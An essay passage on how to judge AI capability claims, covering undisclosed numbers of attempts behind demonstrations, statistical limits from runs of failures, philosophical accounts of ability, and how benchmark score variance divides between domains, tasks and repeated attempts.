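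Three withdrawals in 722 is a tiny share, but it counts only errors that someone had found by then. Errors can also spread from one paper to another. The release's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers (whether a method exists for deciding which equations have solutions in fractions) builds on two other new papers in the collection, so an undetected mistake in either would undermine it too. It makes sense to start by checking the papers that others depend on.

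The day after the release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that "we know nothing about the failure rate." This is overstated, because the count of attempted problems gives the failure rate across the whole list. His claim that outsiders do not know the procedure is better supported, since OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

Counting failed attempts also raises the cost of a result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro service. If the failed attempts took equally long, the model used about 32 hours of computing for each problem on which it made progress. That is still very cheap for a research result in mathematics, but it is more than ten times the reported three hours.

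### Protein designs

In November 2026 OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins that its GPT-6.2 model had helped design. Each protein was meant to attach to one of five target molecules. About 11 percent did, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

The 11 percent success rate for protein designs is better compared with the 9 percent of open mathematical problems on which the model made some progress than with the three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts. The manuscripts contained answers that had already passed a selection, while the 11 percent takes into account the designs that failed the final test. The 11 and 9 percent rates are similar, but designing a protein and solving an open problem are such different tasks that the similarity may mean little.

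The proofs and the protein designs differ more in how they are checked than in how often they succeed. Checking another proof in Lean takes only some computing, while a laboratory has to make and test every protein. Specialised biology models also helped to supply the protein sequences and choose which candidates to test, so 11 percent is the success rate of the whole pipeline. GPT-6.2's unfiltered designs might do better or worse. If every design had the same independent 11 percent chance, a laboratory that tested ten would have a 69 percent chance of finding at least one that binds, which is useful to someone who needs only one working protein and can run ten tests.

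### What a demonstration shows

Companies often introduce a new system with an impressive example, such as a video of an agent that plans and books a holiday without a mistake. If the company recorded many attempts and chose the best, it used best-of-n sampling without disclosing n.

One real success shows that the probability of success per attempt is above zero, but little more unless the audience knows how many attempts were made. If that probability is 0.001, a company that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one success to show. More attempts can make up for a lower probability, so if it is one in a million, a million attempts give the same 63 percent chance.

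If the company made only one attempt and it succeeded, the audience can be 95 percent confident that p is at least 5 percent, because a system with a smaller p would have succeeded less than one time in 20. If the company made 1,000 attempts and shows one success without giving the total number of successes, the audience can be equally confident only that p is at least about one in 20,000. If the company keeps n secret, the audience can't set any lower limit on p above zero.

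A company can also choose the task. If it tries 100 tasks once each and shows only the one that worked, the audience learns something about that task and almost nothing about the other 99. OpenAI made an announcement of this kind in August 2026, two months before its larger release, presenting solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's statement that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its usual prices. Willison (2026) took this as the price of each solution and pointed out that there was no news of how many problems had cost as much without being solved.

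theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, soon passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions. If that were true, and each failure cost as much as Willison's figure for a success, the price per solution would be $100,000 instead of $2,000. The ten proofs would be just as good, but there would be less reason to expect the model to solve a new problem.

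One remedy is to fix the list of problems before the model sees them. The research group Epoch AI keeps such a list of unsolved problems, which *About FrontierMath* says can provide something of a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. Another project, First Proof, gave several systems the same ten research questions. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, June 2026) reported that the best system got six or seven right. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but nobody could leave the failures out of the count.

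Another remedy is to agree on n in advance. In 2022, for example, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader known as Vitor that, by June 2025, an image generator would be able to follow complicated descriptions. They settled on five descriptions, including a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. The system would draw ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five descriptions, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

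These terms set a fairly easy pass@10 test. A generator that got each description right in only one picture in 15 would have an even chance of winning the bet for Alexander. At one in five, it would win 99 percent of the time. Alexander claimed victory within months, using pictures from Google's Imagen, but readers disputed whether they matched the descriptions. In 2025 he announced that he had won with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The early dispute was partly about the verifier, because agreeing on ten pictures had not settled how strictly to judge them.

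### What a run of failures shows

If a system makes n independent attempts at a task and all of them fail, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that p, the chance of success on each attempt, is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. This equals 0.05 when pn is about 3, so if p were larger than 3/n, the probability of n failures in a row would be below 5 percent.

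After 100 failures, then, p is probably below 3 percent. The rule is less accurate for short runs. For ten failures, it gives a limit of 30 percent, while the exact calculation gives 26 percent. A single failure only puts p below 95 percent. For any one of the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no reported progress, one failed attempt would therefore be very weak evidence that the model couldn't solve it with more tries.

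Even a low limit on p can leave a high chance of success over many attempts. If a tester sees 100 failures in a row, p may still be 0.03, which would give 100 attempts by somebody else a 95 percent chance of including at least one success. To be 95 percent confident that this chance is below 5 percent, the tester would need to see about 5,800 failures in a row. This matters most when the other person can recognise a success, as some attackers can.

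The rule assumes that the tester's verifier accepts all right answers. If it accepts only half of them, 100 apparent failures put p below about 6 percent instead of 3. The rule also assumes that the next person uses the system under the same conditions. Better tools, clearer instructions or more time per attempt would change p, and failures under the old conditions can't show how high it could go.

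## What counts as having a capability

We might know a system's exact success probability on a task and still not know whether to say it can do the task. For example, if a system proves a theorem on one attempt in fifty (p = 0.02), it is unclear whether we should say it can prove the theorem.

A model might succeed at a task on some attempts but fail on most, even in normal conditions. On the possibility view, it can do the task, because any success establishes the ability. On the reliability view, it can't, because having an ability means succeeding on most attempts in normal conditions. On the graded view, the success rate and the conditions fully describe the ability, and "can" is a rough word for a high enough success rate, as "tall" is for height.

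### Darts and cards

The best-known argument against the possibility view comes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny's *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975). Kenny's target was the theory that being able to do something is a matter of its being possible, in some restricted sense, that one does it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reconstructs it, the argument runs as follows:

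1. If ability is a kind of possibility, it obeys the logical laws of possibility.
2. One of those laws is that whatever happens is possible. So anyone who does a thing is able to do it.
3. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it.
4. So ability breaks the law, and is not a kind of possibility.

A defender can reply that some logics of possibility lack the law in step 2. Kenny's other example rules out this reply because it conflicts with a law that even the weakest standard logic of possibility has. This law says that if "A or B" is possible, then A is possible or B is possible. Kenny can always pick a card that is either red or black from a pack, but he can't pick a red card on request, or a black one.

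Mark Brown answered in 1988 with a proposal that, in simplified form, counts a person as able to do something if some option open to them would lead to it in every relevant outcome. Drawing the top card always yields a card that is red or black, but not always a red one, so the proposal matches Kenny's verdicts. It still explains ability in terms of possible situations, but it is in effect a reliability view, because one lucky situation is no longer enough.

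### General and specific abilities

Another reply is that "able" has two meanings. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball has what philosophers call the specific ability to serve, while the same player miles from any court has only the general ability. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, says nobody should think one bull's-eye proves a general ability to hit bull's-eyes. The dispute is about whether the hopeless player had the specific ability to hit the bull's-eye on that throw.

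Mandelkern argues from a new kind of evidence that ability does not require control over the result. Susie is five and hits the bull's-eye about once in a thousand throws. The natural answer to "What is the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm?" is 0.1 percent. If ability required control, the answer would be zero, because Susie certainly has no such control. The chance that she will be able to hit it also differs from the chance that she will hit it. If there is only a 50 percent chance that she throws at all, the chance of a hit falls to 0.05 percent, but the chance that she is able to hit it still seems to be 0.1 percent.

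In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan gives a counterexample to the claim that success always proves ability. A darts player who never misses the board but cannot aim is about to throw at a board divided into a million numbered regions. The dart will certainly hit one of them, so if the claim were true, there would be a particular region that the player can hit on this throw, which is implausible. Yet Boylan grants that once the dart has landed, it is hard to deny that the player was able to hit that spot. *Ability and Possibility* explains such mixed judgments by arguing that "can" is ambiguous, so that an accidental performance is enough on one reading but not on another.

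Claims about AI capabilities are nearly always general, so they don't depend on who is right about single throws. A company that says its model can find security flaws means more than that the model once found one. For general claims like this, Kenny's darts player is a good counterexample to the idea that one success is enough.

One failure does not disprove a general ability either. A good golfer who misses an easy putt can still sink such putts, and an agent that fails because a server has crashed may still be able to build websites. Heering, in *Failure and Success in Agency*, goes further and argues that people can exercise an ability even when they fail, since much of what they do consists of making mistakes. Some machine-learning researchers have reached a similar position for practical reasons. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that a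 model may fail a single test item because of an unstable output, ambiguous wording or an error in reading its answer. It therefore defines a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour over groups of similar items.

### How often is often enough?

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) defends the "success view", on which having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. For actions, these are the relevant situations in which the person intends to do the thing.

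No single success rate seems right as the threshold for every task. A baseball batter who gets a hit in three of every ten official attempts is a star. Kenny said he could not spell "seize", even though he got it right half the time, because he never knew whether the e or the i came first and had to guess. A threshold of 40 percent would count Kenny as able to spell the word but the batter as unable to hit.

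Judging a capability requires comparing the success rate with a chance baseline, the rate someone without the skill would achieve on the same task. A person guessing between two spellings will be right half the time, while a person with no training would almost never get a hit off a professional pitcher.

Susie, the darts player in Kenny's example, fails this test. The inner bull's-eye takes up about 0.14 percent of a standard board's scoring area, so a dart that lands at random within that area hits it about once in 700 throws. Susie hits it once in a thousand throws, which is no better than chance.

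Suppose a system finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts. The proof has 40 steps, and at each step only one of five plausible moves works. Someone who picked moves at random would find the proof about once in 10^28 attempts.

| Task | Success rate | Rate by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kenny spells "seize" | 50% | 50% |
| Susie hits the bull's-eye | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| The system proves the theorem | 0.1% | about 1 in 10^28 |

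The system succeeds as rarely as Susie, but only its success shows skill. If all the steps are equally hard, a system that completes the proof once in a thousand attempts must pick the right move about 84 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a guesser. A system can therefore have considerable skill at each step of a long task and still rarely complete it.

To apply the test, a tester calculates how likely a guesser would be to match or beat the observed number of successes in the same number of attempts. A thousand random dart throws would hit the bull's-eye at least once about 75 percent of the time, so one hit in a thousand is no evidence of skill. The chance that a thousand random attempts would include the proof is about one in 10^25.

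How much the test shows depends on its baseline. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, describes the weakest baseline, an imaginary model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random whatever the question. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, so on the possibility view it can prove every theorem whose proof fits within its output. That is a good reason to reject the possibility view, but beating UNIFORM shows little, since any system that writes grammatical English does far better. Guessing among plausible steps is a fairer comparison for a system that writes proofs. A 2 percent success rate may also be no better than chance. For example, a system that names the right US state for one photograph in fifty does only as well as random guessing among the fifty states.

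Beating chance shows some skill, though it doesn't mean the system will succeed when asked. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts nearly always fails, but with a proof checker and 5,000 independent attempts, it has a 99 percent chance of finding the proof. Similarly, if the person in Kenny's card example may look at each card, put it back, shuffle and draw again, they have a 99.9 percent chance of finding a red card within ten draws. In both cases, the ability belongs to the combination of repeated attempts and a check. Harding and Sharadin accordingly distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it.

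### Competence and performance

Some failures seem to hide an ability. Native English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" even though they know the past tense of "swim". In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, what a person does with that knowledge. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines need the same distinction.

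His examples come from research on infants and animals. Infants may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that the toys will fall. Psychologists therefore tested them with puppet shows, which required no grasping. The infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did know that objects fall. A chimpanzee that grows up among English speakers doesn't learn to speak, perhaps because it has the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so he apparently lacked the competence for language.

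Machines have produced both results too. Image-recognition networks labelled patterns of noise as familiar objects such as crossword puzzles. The labels looked bizarre until Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the same kind of short list, and people picked the machines' labels more often than chance would predict. But when Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, all nine stayed at or near chance, and Firestone could find no superficial obstacle to explain the failure. Those networks are old, so their failure is weak evidence about current systems.

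On this account, an intermittent failure looks like a slip of the tongue. If the system succeeds well above chance, it has the relevant knowledge, and something interfered on the attempts that failed. A persistent failure could mean either that the system lacks the competence or that something always interferes.

The comparison with slips can be misleading when the interference comes from random token sampling. Suppose a proof depends on one token, and the model gives the right token a probability of 90 percent. At temperature zero the software always picks that token, so random sampling was an obstacle. But if the right token has a probability of 40 percent and a wrong one has 60 percent, the system succeeds only because of random sampling, on 40 percent of its attempts, and always fails at temperature zero.

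Claims of competence can also become untestable. After any failure, a defender can say that the system has the competence but the instructions were wrong. No number of failures can refute this, because there are always other instructions to try. The studies of infants and chimpanzees avoided this problem by naming a specific obstacle, removing it and observing what happened. Nim's failure therefore counted against the claim that only the vocal tract kept chimpanzees from learning language.

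A tester who removes an obstacle must not also supply the answer, for example by spelling out every step of a proof in the instructions. Trying many different instructions can also produce a false success. A system that guesses on ten yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. If a tester tries 1,000 wordings of the instructions and the system guesses afresh each time, there is about a 62 percent chance that at least one wording will get a perfect score. The tester therefore needs to retest the winning wording on new questions.

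### Trying and succeeding

Harding and Sharadin aim to combine reliability with competence. They say, roughly, that a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. An output counts as a try at addition if the best explanation for it is that it was directed at adding. "Trying" in this sense doesn't imply anything about a mind.

They add this condition because even reliable success can be a coincidence. Their example is Kevin, who correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised the answers for these vases, or he may be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Either way, he would score far above chance and pass the chance-baseline test.

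Harding and Sharadin's test is to change the question. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, its answer should change when the tester changes 23 to 24, and stay the same when the tester replaces "+" with "plus". A model following an instruction to answer 57 to everything would fail the first check, and one told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 would probably fail the second. They propose discarding the outputs that fail such checks and measuring reliability on the rest.

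On Harding and Sharadin's account, two systems with the same success rate can differ in whether they have a capability. Suppose each gives 20 correct answers to 1,000 prompts. One refused the other 980 prompts, so it succeeded whenever it tried. The other tried every time and failed 980 times. The first system probably has the capability, although Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. The second lacks it, unless it does much better in some other conditions. The difference matters for dangerous abilities. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model on human preferences mostly makes it less likely to try harmful tasks, while its success rate when it does try stays largely the same.

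The account therefore counts a failure against a capability only if the model was trying to do the task. The model must succeed reliably when it tries, but one favourable set of conditions is enough. Harding and Sharadin also let the standard of reliability vary. For some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, they say a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

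Their test has trouble with systems that are merely erratic. Suppose a model really is adding, but gives the right answer, 57, on six attempts in ten and 56 on the other four. When a tester rewords the question after a wrong answer, the model will often answer 57 instead. The tester may treat that change as a failed check and not count the 56 as a try. If this happens often, the discarded mistakes make the model look more reliable than it is. A tester can avoid this by asking each version of the question many times and comparing how often each answer appears. Harding and Sharadin present their test as only one way to apply the account, and they accept that behaviour alone may not settle what a model was trying to do. Researchers may also have to examine its internal workings.

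### How the standard changes the profile

The choice of standard changes how jagged a system looks. Here is an imaginary system, with a threshold of 90 percent for the reliability view:

| Task | p | Possibility view | Reliability view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a letter | 0.99 | can | can |
| Repair a program | 0.6 | can | cannot |
| Prove a theorem | 0.02 | can | cannot |
| Count the people in a photograph | 0 | cannot | cannot |

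On the possibility view, this system's only gap is counting. On the reliability view, its only strength is translation, and the theorem that looked like a peak is as much of a gap as counting. The graded view is the best of the three for reporting results because it keeps all four numbers, as long as the conditions and the chance baseline are reported too. It doesn't determine which numbers are good enough, because that depends on how someone wants to use the system.

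The effect is also large for real systems. On E-Bench, the model Kimi-K3 solved 88 percent of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 59 percent all three times. On the possibility view, the share of tasks it cannot do is at most 12 percent, since more attempts could only add to the tasks it has solved. If ability requires success every time, that share is at least 41 percent.

Anyone who uses a system's jagged profile to argue for or against its general ability therefore has to state which standard they are using. A famous proof cited as evidence of general ability is usually a single success, and a miscounted photograph cited as evidence against it is usually a single failure. Using both standards at once can make a system look jagged even if it performs equally well on every task. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of success on every task and makes three independent attempts at each.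 On average, it would succeed at least once on seven tasks in eight, and fail at least once on seven in eight.

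## How much of an uneven profile is variation between attempts

Suppose a system succeeds on 90 percent of its attempts at mathematics problems and 50 percent of its attempts at questions about images. If we pick one of the two domains at random, then a task, then an attempt, and score the attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure, the average score is 0.7. Scores vary around that average because domains differ, tasks within a domain differ, and attempts at the same task differ.

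The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It is convenient here because the contributions of the three sources add up:

total variance = variance between domains + variance between tasks within a domain + average of p(1 − p)

The last term is the variation between attempts. For a single task it is p(1 − p), which is 0 if the system always or never succeeds and highest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5. The total depends only on the average score, m, and equals m(1 − m), which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in this example. The two domains are each 0.2 from the average, one above and one below, so they contribute 0.2², or 0.04.

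How the other 0.17 divides depends on what lies behind the two scores. Suppose that every mathematics problem has p = 0.9. The image questions might all have p = 0.5, or the system might always answer half of them correctly and never the other half:

| Source of variance | All image questions have p = 0.5 | Half always solved, half never |
|---|---|---|
| Between domains | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Between tasks within a domain | 0 | 0.125 |
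| Between attempts | 0.17 | 0.045 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The domain scores are the same in both cases, but variation between attempts makes up 81 percent of the total in one and 21 percent in the other. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeated attempts at the same tasks.

The boundary between the first two rows depends partly on how the tester defines a domain. If the system reads photographs well and charts badly, a tester who treats photographs and charts as separate domains will find more variance between domains and less within them.

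### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. If b is the variance of p across tasks and w is the average of p(1 − p), then

ICC = b / (b + w).

The ICC is also the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task. An ICC of 1 means that each task has the same outcome on every attempt, and an ICC of 0 means that all tasks have the same p.

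The ICC does not measure how much domains differ, because b combines the first two rows of the table. In the example, the ICC is 0.19 if every image question has p = 0.5 and 0.79 if half are always solved and half never are, but the gap between the domains is 40 points in both cases. Researchers also usually calculate the ICC for one benchmark at a time, so it often includes no comparison between domains.

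*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed published measurements, based on 64 attempts at each question of GAIA, a test for AI assistants that search the web and use other tools. On the hardest of GAIA's three levels, which has 26 questions, the ICC was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5. About 70 percent of the variance for GPT-4o was therefore between attempts at the same question. Both models are now well behind the frontier, so these figures don't describe current models, but they show how easily the ICC can mislead.

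Mustahsan and colleagues read the rise from 0.304 to 0.629 as a gain in consistency. Their own figures point the other way. The chance that two attempts at the same question will disagree is twice the average of p(1 − p), which can be worked out from the variances they report. They also tested the models on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires finding and combining facts from several documents:

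| Test and model (with web search) | Average success | ICC | Two attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 3, GPT-4o | 7% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA level 3, GPT-5 | 44% | 0.63 | 19% |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o | 64% | 0.74 | 13% |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 77% | 0.50 | 18% |

GPT-5's attempts disagreed more often than GPT-4o's on both tests, yet its ICC was higher on one and lower on the other. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o was consistent mainly because nearly every question was too hard for it. This left little variance between questions, so its ICC was low. ICCs are therefore hard to compare across models with very different average scores unless the tester also reports the average of p(1 − p).

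Too few attempts make the ICC look too high. Suppose every task has p = 0.5 and a tester makes two attempts at each. By luck, a quarter of the tasks will show a success rate of 0, half will show 0.5 and a quarter will show 1. Uncorrected, those rates have a variance of 0.125 and give an ICC of 0.33, when the true value is 0. In the GAIA data, the ICC estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest level fell from 0.428 with two attempts per question to 0.304 with 64. Subtracting w divided by the number of attempts from b corrects for this by removing the part that luck explains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tried a similar correction on comparisons of two models with five answers per question. Without it, the estimates of variance between questions were off by about 70 percent, even with 2,000 questions.

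Some of what looks like variation between attempts comes from the verifier. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models decide 50 times which of two fixed answers was better, and on average 13.6 percent of the verdicts went against the majority. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so a model that only compares an answer with a known solution should do better. But a grader that randomly rejects 5 percent of right answers will make a system that always succeeds at a task appear to have a p of 0.95. Mustahsan and colleagues used a language model to grade answers and counted any attempt that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so some of the variation they measured between attempts comes from the grader and the time limit.

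### Estimates from other tests

Most other estimates put the larger share of variance between tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports ICCs from 0.59 to 0.95 across models on a programming test, so variation between attempts accounts for 5 to 41 percent of the variance. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It solved 10 tasks every time, 35 on some attempts, and 83 never. About 34 percent of the variance was between attempts.

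Wang's data suggest a larger share. Across many tests, Wang found that the questions' success probabilities roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters m and 1 − m, where m is the average score. This distribution is U-shaped, with many questions near 0, many near 1 and fewer in between. Exactly half of its variance lies between attempts, so the ICC is 0.5. The ICC of a typical single model is probably higher, because Wang fitted the curve to the pooled answers of several models with similar scores. In pooled answers, a question that one model always solves and another never does looks like a question with p = 0.5. Wang also found that better models had more questions near the two extremes, which raises the ICC.

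The share due to variation between attempts also depends on the temperature setting. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang compared pairs of models at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both, but at 0.8 most of it came from variation between attempts, while at 0.2 most came from differences between questions.

In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) report that about 54 percent of the variance in their agents' scores was noise between runs. This figure compares repeated runs with changes to the agent, and it contains no information about how much tasks or domains differ. They gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshifts of galaxies from images, and ran each of 432 configurations five times on every task. The configurations varied the instructions, the time limit, the underlying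 model and two other features. Differences between configurations accounted for the other 46 percent of the variance, which is the study's intraclass correlation (ICC). The analysis left out runs that had not made a genuine attempt, and it subtracted each task's average before pooling the tasks, which removed the differences in average score between tasks.

The experiment does show how much the set-up can change the variation between attempts. On the redshift task, about nine in ten completed runs failed to meet a minimal standard when the agent received no extra information. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave it a full recipe, every completed run matched the reference score.

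### What averaging removes

Variation between attempts matters much less for the average score on a large test than for a single outcome. If the attempts are independent and the tester makes one per task, the standard deviation of the score on N tasks is

√(average of p(1 − p) / N).

When every p is 0.5, the noisiest case, the score from one run has a standard deviation of 11 points over 20 tasks and 2.2 points over 500. Luck affects both scores when two such tests are compared, so the gap between them has a larger standard deviation, 16 points for 20-task tests and 3.2 points for 500-task tests. A 30-point gap could therefore be luck if each test has 20 tasks, but not if each has 500.

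A chart of many small tests can make an even system look jagged. If a system has a 50% chance of success on every task in ten domains and the tester runs 20 tasks from each, the best and worst domain scores will differ by 34 percentage points on average. With 500 tasks from each, they will differ by about 7. A single striking failure is a test with only one task, where the standard deviation of this system's score is 50 points.

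*GIM* (2026), a test with 820 questions, averaged five runs of each model, but a single run would have ranked the models in nearly the same order.

*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about engineering drawings from three domains, in three separate runs. The standard deviation between runs was 0.3 to 3.0 points for a model's average over the three domains, and up to 6.6 points for a single domain. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 57 percent of the questions about mechanical drawings correctly but only 32 percent of those about transport drawings. Even if all questions within a domain had the same p, luck would give that gap a standard deviation of only about 3 points, so the gap is far too large to be variation between attempts. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored between 46 and 48 percent in all three domains, and differences that small could easily be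 luck.

Running more attempts does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from which tasks the test happens to contain. Even if Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answers on every attempt, another set of questions about the same kinds of drawings could produce a different gap. The standard deviation from the choice of questions would be about 6 points, or somewhat more because many questions share a drawing. Milletarì and Kundu warn against treating repeated attempts as new tasks. In their example with 20 tasks, this mistake makes the margin of error keep shrinking as the tester adds runs, while the correct margin still reflects that there are only 20 tasks. A fixed total number of attempts is therefore better spread over many tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if b is five times w, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68 percent lower than 40 attempts at each of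 10.

When two models answer the same questions, most of the differences between questions cancel out of the comparison, because both models usually find the same questions hard. The luck of each attempt does not cancel, which is why Wang found that variation between attempts was usually the larger source of noise in such comparisons, and that averaging several answers per question could make them much more precise. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, differences between questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as variation between attempts. This result does not apply to a gap between two domains, because the domains share no questions and the differences between questions therefore do not cancel.

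### When attempts are not independent

All of these calculations assume that luck on one task is independent of luck on the next. That assumption does not hold in *WatchPoint*, where agents worked through 50 web projects, each a sequence of 20 tasks. An agent that failed a task twice had to skip the rest of the project, and the skipped tasks counted as failures.

*WatchPoint* ran one model twice at temperature zero. In the second run, a diagnostic tool gave the agent advice after a failed first attempt. Since the tool could not directly affect first attempts, the paper treats any difference in their results as noise. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5 percent) switched between success and failure, but the overall first-attempt success rate fell only from 18.0 to 16.4 percent. In a similar pair of runs with a stronger model, 12.7 percent of tasks switched, and the success rate on one project fell from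 60 to 25 percent.

The control is flawed because the tool can affect first attempts. If the tool helps the agent solve a task on the second attempt, the agent gets to try later tasks that it would otherwise have skipped. But results also changed in projects that did not use the tool. In one, the share of tasks solved within two attempts fell from 50 percent to 0.

Because the tasks are linked, a project can lose many points from one early failure. The noise then averages out more slowly than the formula implies, as if the test had far fewer than 1,000 tasks.

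In LED-BENCH, nine of the 11 models scored lower on the third run than on the first. This may be luck, since at least nine would move in the same direction about 7 percent of the time if the direction were random for each model. Something may also have changed between the runs, such as a setting at the companies that host the models. A change that affects a whole run would not average out with more questions, but more runs on different days would help.

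### The same domains under different measures

Even with perfect knowledge of every p, the size of a gap between domains depends on the measure. Take the two domains with average scores of 90 and 50 percent again. Within each domain, p may be uniform (the same for every task) or fixed (1 for some tasks and 0 for the others). The table gives the stronger domain's lead in percentage points, first on single attempts, then when one success in five is enough (pass@5), and then when all five must succeed (pass^5):

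| Stronger domain | Weaker domain | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 40 | 3 | 56 |
| Uniform | Fixed | 40 | 50 | 9 |
| Fixed | Uniform | 40 | −7 | 87 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If every task within a domain has the same probability of success p, allowing five attempts nearly closes the gap between the two domains. If the model instead always solves some tasks in the weaker domain and always fails the rest, the gap on pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) grows to 50 points, but on pass^5 (success on all five) the weaker domain scores almost as high as the stronger one.

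In the third row, the domains' ranking reverses on pass@5 because the system always fails a tenth of the tasks in its "stronger" domain but has a fair chance at every task in its "weaker" one. So which domain counts as a weakness depends on how many attempts the user can make.

The same system could look much smoother or much more jagged if the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues used pass@5 or pass^5 instead of average scores.

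Real domains fall between two extremes, one where every task has the same chance of being solved and one where each task is either always or never solved. The small coding agent had an average score of 19.5 percent. If it had had the same chance of solving every task, it would have solved 82 percent of them at least once in eight attempts and almost none every time. It actually solved 35 percent at least once and 8 percent every time, so most of its failures were on tasks it failed in all eight attempts.

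### All three levels together

No study described here reports the variance between domains, between tasks and between attempts for each system, but several measure two of the three. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) divides a large multiple-choice test into domains, subjects and questions, but has no repeated attempts. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates questions, rewordings and repeated runs, but not domains.

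*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 30,000 attempts by agents on nine benchmarks. Few attempts repeated the same task with the same model and the same scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The paper therefore could not separate luck in a single attempt from a particular model and scaffold being well suited to a particular task. It also found that a different scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score, so part of an agent's uneven profile may come from its scaffold rather than its model.

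*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring all three. It ran 12 models 30 times each on six tests, ranging from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets, and divided up the variance of the individual results. Differences between tests, models and questions, and the ways these combine, accounted for about 72 percent. Shifts that affected a whole run accounted for 0.6 percent, and the number of tokens used for 0.8 percent. The remaining 26.7 percent was unexplained.

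That unexplained part is probably mostly variation between attempts. Potatmitis and colleagues had already accounted for how well each model does on each question, which leaves the variation in its results on that question from run to run. Adding the two small items brings variation between attempts to about 28 percent of the total. But the total also includes differences between the 12 models, which aren't part of any one model's profile. For a single model, the total would be smaller and the share from variation between attempts probably larger.

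The results that Li and colleagues published for LED-BENCH allow a rough estimate of all three levels for single models. Within a domain, the variance of the score from run to run is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the number of questions. Multiplying the published variances by the number of questions therefore gives the variation between attempts. The domain scores give the variance between domains, and whatever is left of m(1 − m) lies between questions within a domain. Averaged over the 11 models, the result is:

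| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Between domains | 2% |
| Between questions within a domain | 53% |
| Between attempts at one question | 45% |

With only three runs per model, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent, and any change that affected whole runs would inflate it. It is still in line with the other estimates. Variation between attempts made up 37 percent of the variance for GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions and 50 percent on FRAMES, and 34 percent for the small coding agent. A share of between a quarter and a half seems typical, though some models are well below that on programming tests.

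The models were better in some domains than in others, even though domains account for only 2 percent of the variance. Even for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with its 26-point gap, the share is only about 5 percent. Variance uses squared distances, and a 26-point gap is small next to the 100 points between a success and a failure. Averaging over a hundred or more questions removes most of the variation between questions and between attempts but leaves the difference between domains.

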